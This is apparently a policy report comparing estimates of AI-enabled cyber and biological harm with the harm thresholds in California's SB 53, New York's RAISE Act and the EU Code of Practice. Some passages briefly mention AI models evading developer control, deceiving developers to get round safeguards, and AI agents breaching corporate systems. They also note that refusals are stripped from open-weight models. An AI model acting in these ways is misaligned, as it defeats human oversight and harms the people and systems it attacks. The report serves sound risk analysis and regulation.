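To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues present this as a target for auditors to check, because nobody has shown that any company's vetting meets it.

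### Weaknesses of the estimate

Most of these inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The world total is the best supported, but it still ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm from public access is proportional to it, ranging from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The researchers made the figures for the ten types of attack add up to the world total, so the rows are not independent evidence.

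The rows for the largest attacks are hard to believe. They imply six successful $3 billion attacks on critical infrastructure and more than one $10 billion national-scale attack each year. NotPetya cost about $10 billion and may have been the most expensive cyberattack ever. Removing these attacks would barely change the $67.9 billion, because AI adds almost nothing to them in the model. But it would leave $30 billion of the baseline unexplained.

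The calculation also assumes that AI does not make existing attackers more successful. AI raises the success rate for stealing passwords from 10% to 12%, but only in the extra 16 million attempts, while the original 80 million still succeed 10% of the time. If existing attackers used the same model and achieved the same higher success rates in the first six types of attack, they would add another $96.5 billion in harm a year, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

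The estimate gives little support to the proposed threshold. Even if a model never completed the 32 steps, the estimated added harm would be $49.9 billion a year, since most of it comes from common crimes such as password theft. The estimated harm from a model well below the threshold would therefore exceed $1 billion many times over. Anterola and colleagues accept that the case for the threshold depends on the change in 2026 from no completed attacks to some, rather than on the dollar estimate.

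Success in the test also may not predict success against real firms. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated probabilities for each step of an attack on a large firm, mostly taken from SaferAI's ransomware model, they got an 8.4% chance of success instead of 60%. They did not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would cut the estimate of the added harm from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

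The estimate does not account for AI-assisted defence, although defenders already use AI against the common crimes that make up 73% of the added harm. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from those crimes, the estimate would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of it, the estimate would fall to about $18 billion. In either case, public access would still add more than $1 billion of harm a year, provided that the figures for large firms are roughly right.

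Anterola and colleagues took the $1 billion figure from California's law, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, but they compare it with the total from a year of separate crimes. A hundred thousand thefts of $10,000 cost $1 billion, but none of them comes near the legal threshold. In their table, only two types of attack cost $1 billion or more per attack, and AI adds about one such attack every 380 years. Costs vary within each type, so some cheaper types could occasionally produce a loss that large. If one in ten successful attacks through software suppliers did, for example, AI would add one about every 29 years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference, so their result is not a forecast of catastrophes.

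### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks and decided not to publish a number. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and looked for a test they could use as AISI's simulated network had been used. They wanted one that covered the whole process, that several organisations had validated, and that the best models had not already mastered, but no test met all three conditions. Models have nearly mastered the written questions about planning, but hardly any tests cover the later stages, where the main obstacles are physical work and hands-on skill.

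The lack of data on sophisticated biological attacks is a deeper problem. Researchers can eventually correct a wrong estimate of cybercrime with surveys, insurance claims and police records. But there have been almost no attempts at a sophisticated biological attack, and none has been completed. Experts can therefore refine their guesses about success rates and death tolls, but they can't check them against real attacks.

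Righetti faced the same gaps but published a figure, with wide ranges and his reasoning for each input. Readers can therefore see which assumption matters most, as the arithmetic on willingness shows. Anterola and colleagues feared giving an impression of precision, but they also guessed most of the inputs to their own cyber estimate, so the contrast with it is less sharp than they suggest. The cyber estimate's main advantage is the total of $500 billion, which at least ties the guesses to real losses.

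Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence that a biological threshold would need, but do not give a figure. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Developers would strengthen safeguards if the simulated increase in the chance of success passed a limit set in advance, such as a doubling, and if it came from the stages that now hold attackers back, not from planning alone. Anterola and colleagues expect these stages to become less of an obstacle as AI gets better at designing biological agents and running automated laboratories.

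### Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies rely too much on test scores and narrow scenarios. They found that the companies' thresholds varied widely. The developer Magic had one of the most specific, which would be met if a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a basic policy of refusing requests.

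One proposal is to estimate risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which affect which. For each quantity, the analyst estimates how likely each possible value is, given every combination of values of the quantities that affect it. When new evidence arrives about one quantity, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

For example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model makes fraudulent emails much more convincing. If it does, 8% of recipients will fall for them, and if it doesn't, 3% will, so the expected share of victims is 4.5%. The analyst then runs a trial that gives a worrying result 80% of the time when a model is that convincing and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the result is worrying, the chance that the model is much more convincing rises from 30% to 63%, and the expected share of victims rises to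 6.2%. The network would then update the estimated number of frauds and their cost.

Anterola and colleagues mostly multiply single numbers, and their model leaves out the correlation between steps. A network can account for that correlation by including attackers' skill as a quantity that affects several steps at once. Anterola and colleagues recommend a similar diagram for a later version of their model. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the network approach on AI-assisted email fraud, a crime with plenty of data, and do not propose a definitive threshold. For an attack that has never happened, every probability in the network would still come from judgement, and a large network needs many more probabilities than a simple formula does.

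### Should a risk estimate decide a release?

Anterola and colleagues intend their $67.9 billion estimate to help developers set capability thresholds, rather than to decide directly whether a release goes ahead. This follows advice from Koessler and colleagues on how to use risk estimates.

A company can set and explain a capability threshold before it has a model to sell, which gives outsiders time to object to the estimate behind it. If each release instead depended on a new estimate, a company that wanted to launch could choose inputs that lowered the estimated harm, and nobody could easily prove them wrong.

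In the harmonisation study, the same model adds more than 400 times as much harm with open weights as it does when only vetted customers can use it. A developer therefore has to judge a model's safeguards as well as its capability, and an estimate can show which part of the safeguards most needs testing. When access is limited to vetted customers, the estimated added harm of $0.32 billion depends heavily on the assumption that criminal gangs attacking large firms would keep only 0.9% of their exposure. If they kept 5%, the total would be about $1.05 billion, just above the reference figure. No developer has published the measurements that would show which percentage is closer to the truth.

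## Harm thresholds in law

California's AI law, from which Anterola and colleagues take their reference figure, treats an outcome as catastrophic if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if property damage exceeds $1 billion. New York has since adopted the same two thresholds. Both states require developers to describe how they assess and manage the risk of such outcomes, but neither sets a probability above which a developer must keep a model off the market.

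### How the numbers changed

In 2024, California's legislature passed its first bill on the subject, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

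The table compares the two California bills, SB 1047 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) and SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), with New York's law before amendment (New York State Senate, 2025) and after it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended |
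|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Harm must come from a single incident | No | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

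SB 53 originally set its casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Late amendments lowered it to more than 50 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. New York then copied California's definition almost word for word.

No published risk estimate appears to support any of these numbers. In the findings that open SB 53, legislators mention AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, but they don't estimate how likely either is or explain why the threshold is 50 people rather than 20 or 500. Successive drafts suggest the figures are round numbers settled by negotiation.

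Forecasters have mostly estimated the chance of events that differ from those defined in the laws. The closest match is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its death threshold is about the same as in the state laws, but its damage threshold is a hundred times higher, and it also covers accidents that the laws would leave out.

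### Which attacks count

To count as catastrophic under SB 53, an event must be large enough, and the model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the model's conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

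These conditions exclude much of the cyber risk that researchers have tried to measure. In Halstead and Righetti's worm scenario, AI helps a hacker write a powerful exploit, and the hacker builds and releases the worm. SB 53 counts expert help only for the four kinds of weapon, so even a worm that cost $100 billion would probably fall outside the definition if people directed the attack. The worm might count if an AI agent chose the targets and carried out the attack by itself. SB 1047 did cover cyberattacks for which a model had provided "precise instructions", but only those on critical infrastructure.

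The definition also leaves out most attacks with bombs, guns or vehicles. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would fall outside the definition because a human directed it and the weapon was conventional. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A reasonable argument for the narrower scope is that planning a bombing takes less specialised knowledge than making a biological weapon, so AI probably adds less. But the law's thresholds measure only harm, not how much AI adds.

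SB 53 takes some account of uplift by excluding information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous advice. This avoids the rising baseline that complicates comparisons between successive open models. SB 1047 excluded information available from any source other than a model large enough for the bill to cover, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller model that gave the same information.

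It is also unclear whether sales lost during an outage count as a loss of property. Both current laws refer to damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property, and exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property". If a court excluded lost revenue in the supply chain, which made up most of NotPetya's estimated cost, a similar attack would have to cost about $5 billion in total to pass the $1 billion threshold.

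Inflation will slowly lower SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold in real terms because the law does not adjust it. With inflation of 3% a year, the threshold would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold every year.

### Just below the threshold

Suppose that an AI system acting without human oversight attacks a hospital network and a chemical plant in one incident. Forty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the property damage is $900 million. The incident reaches 80% of the threshold for deaths and serious injuries and 90% of the threshold for property damage. Meeting either threshold would be enough, but the two cannot be added together, so the incident falls short.

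The incident would have passed the damage threshold if it had caused $1.01 billion in damage. The original 40 deaths would also have been enough if 11 survivors had been seriously injured, because the law counts deaths and serious injuries together. Whether an incident meets the threshold could therefore depend on how doctors and lawyers classify a few injuries.

The two thresholds also imply odd comparisons between lives and money. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used for epidemics, the 40 deaths and $900 million in damage amount to $1.25 billion of harm, which is not catastrophic under the law. An incident that killed 51 people and caused no damage would count as catastrophic, although its harm would amount to about $446 million.

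Suppose an AI system helps criminals carry out a thousand separate attacks in a year, each costing $1.5 million. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single attack comes close to SB 53's $1 billion threshold for one incident. A $2 billion attack would meet the threshold, but a 1% yearly chance of one has an expected cost of $20 million a year, far less than that of the thousand smaller attacks.

Earlier texts would have treated the thousand attacks differently. SB 1047 referred to a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a draft of SB 53 that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law doesn't define "incident", so if one AI agent used the same software flaw to break into a thousand companies in a weekend, a prosecutor and the developer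 could disagree about whether that was one incident or a thousand.

Terrorists may be more likely to use AI to cause many small harms than a single disaster. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Lawmakers can reasonably write a special law for large events, since police and ordinary criminal law already deal with small crimes, whereas a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals and insurers. But the total harm from AI could then grow a great deal without any event that meets the law's definition.

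### What developers must assess and report

SB 53 applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a very large model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do about that risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

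The law lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. However, California requires a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of making a material change to its framework, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly.

SB 53 requires developers to assess a risk if it is "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't define those words numerically. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance. The expected deaths are 0.06 and 6 a year. A developer might have to assess both risks, but SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing either model if the developer has followed its own framework and reported honestly.

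SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act went further by prohibiting releases that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Neither specified what probability of harm would be unreasonable, but a court would have had to consider it. American judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that reasoning, a developer would be unreasonable to omit a $5 million safeguard that would remove a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, because the expected harm is $10 million. Risk estimates like those SaferAI and GovAI produce could then have become evidence in court, with both sides arguing over the inputs. New York's lawmakers removed the prohibition when they amended the RAISE Act.

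Developers must also report a "critical safety incident." California gives them 15 days, and New York gives them 72 hours once they have reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require them to alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Developers must report some incidents that fall well below the harm threshold. These include loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, that results in even one death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

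A company may not have to report a loss of control that causes only financial damage. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* notes that AI agents from several leading companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. SB 53 does not require a company to report such a breach if it injures nobody, costs less than $1 billion and does not involve deceiving the developer. The original RAISE Act would have required developers to report any case in which a model acted without a user's request, or in which important controls failed, if the case showed an increased risk of critical harm.

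This matters for estimating risk as well as for enforcement, because near misses and smaller incidents are much more common than disasters and so give analysts more data. If AI-enabled attacks followed the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorism, attacks that kill at least five people would be about 25 times as common as those that kill at least 50. Both states will publish annual summaries of the incidents they review, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but those summaries may contain very little.

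The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer, and 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that makes an event catastrophic. The penalties are for failures such as not publishing a framework or making a misleading statement about risk, not for the disaster itself. Victims may still be able to sue under other laws.

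### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The Act sets no numerical threshold like the 50 people or the $1 billion, so a developer can't avoid the duty by showing that a disaster would fall just short of a number, but it also has less guidance about how bad an outcome has to be.

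The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

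For each risk, a signatory must work out how the model could lead to harm, which the code calls risk modelling. It must then estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score or a description in words. It must compare the estimate with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead.

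This is closer to a risk threshold than anything in the American laws, since it requires the company to consider probability and to stop if the risk is too high. But each company chooses its own limit, and the code tells companies to define their risk tiers mainly by what a model can do. Two developers could estimate the same 0.5% yearly chance of an epidemic and reach opposite decisions while both following the code. The EU's AI Office can challenge a company whose criteria seem too lenient, but it has no official probability limit to compare them with.

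The EU also requires reports of much smaller incidents, including a single death that a model led to, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

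### Why laws count computing power

Lawmakers use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide which companies must comply, because nobody knows in advance how much harm a model will cause. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25, a tenth as many, has capabilities that pose a systemic risk.

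A common rule of thumb estimates training computing as six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about:

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The model would exceed the EU's threshold but be far below California's. A model ten times as large, trained on the same data, would exceed both.

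The main advantage of computing power as a threshold is that a company can calculate it before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether companies can know in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Tests of dangerous capabilities do badly on all three criteria. A company can run them only after it has built the model, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Computing power is also not an arbitrary measure, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

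Training compute is still a crude stand-in for danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same ability. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, so a small company could build it without passing the state threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each task, as AISI found in its simulated attacks, and this adds nothing to the training total.

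Developers can also get around the limit through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the amended act has no such rule. Specialised biology models can also fall outside both state laws, however much computing they use, because the laws apply only to models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed, nevertheless uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, though it acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

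A revenue threshold spares companies that could not easily afford lawyers and risk assessors, and it is simple to check. But a well-funded start-up can train a leading model before it sells anything, and a company that gives away its model's weights may earn little even if millions of people download them. California and New York require smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

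Legislators could reduce these gaps by treating computing power as a first filter, as the EU partly does. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities and number of users. This gives companies less certainty, because they can no longer determine a model's status with a single calculation.

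### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Researchers have begun to use the American thresholds outside the law. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out the probable cause. Casper and colleagues looked for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finished with nine falsifiable predictions and two illustrative, hypothetical scenarios.

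Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his colleagues define a major event as terrorism that passes either of the two thresholds, because some AI laws use these figures. Their definition makes the figures more widely used but adds no evidence for them. It would also cover a terrorist who directs a cyberattack with AI help, which California's SB 53 probably would not.

Casper expects the first such attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine refusals with monitoring of users and conversations, and he thinks the best combinations work well against persistent misuse. But he says that removing an open model's safeguards or strengthening its harmful abilities costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that people can already download about 15,000 models with their refusals removed.

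An attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction only if people had agreed beforehand on which models are well protected. Otherwise, anyone could cite the attack's success as proof that the safeguards were poor. Even with that agreement, one such attack would be substantial evidence against the prediction but would not refute it. If Casper gave his prediction a 90% chance and a critic gave it 50%, such an attack would be five times as likely on the critic's view as on his.

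His remarks about timing are harder to test. He said that "something's eventually going to happen", which could not be disproved by any period without an attack. He also said there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", which could be true even if nothing happens in that time. He was more specific about open models. He thinks they trail closed ones by about six months, so he said an open model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers can check this by giving the models the same tasks, though a match would show only that more people had the ability to attack. He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident to learn from.

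Some terrorism researchers doubt that events of this size are the right focus. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the feared threats are based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Open models are already cheap and accessible, so Casper's argument differs from this one mainly on whether AI will become reliable enough for attackers.
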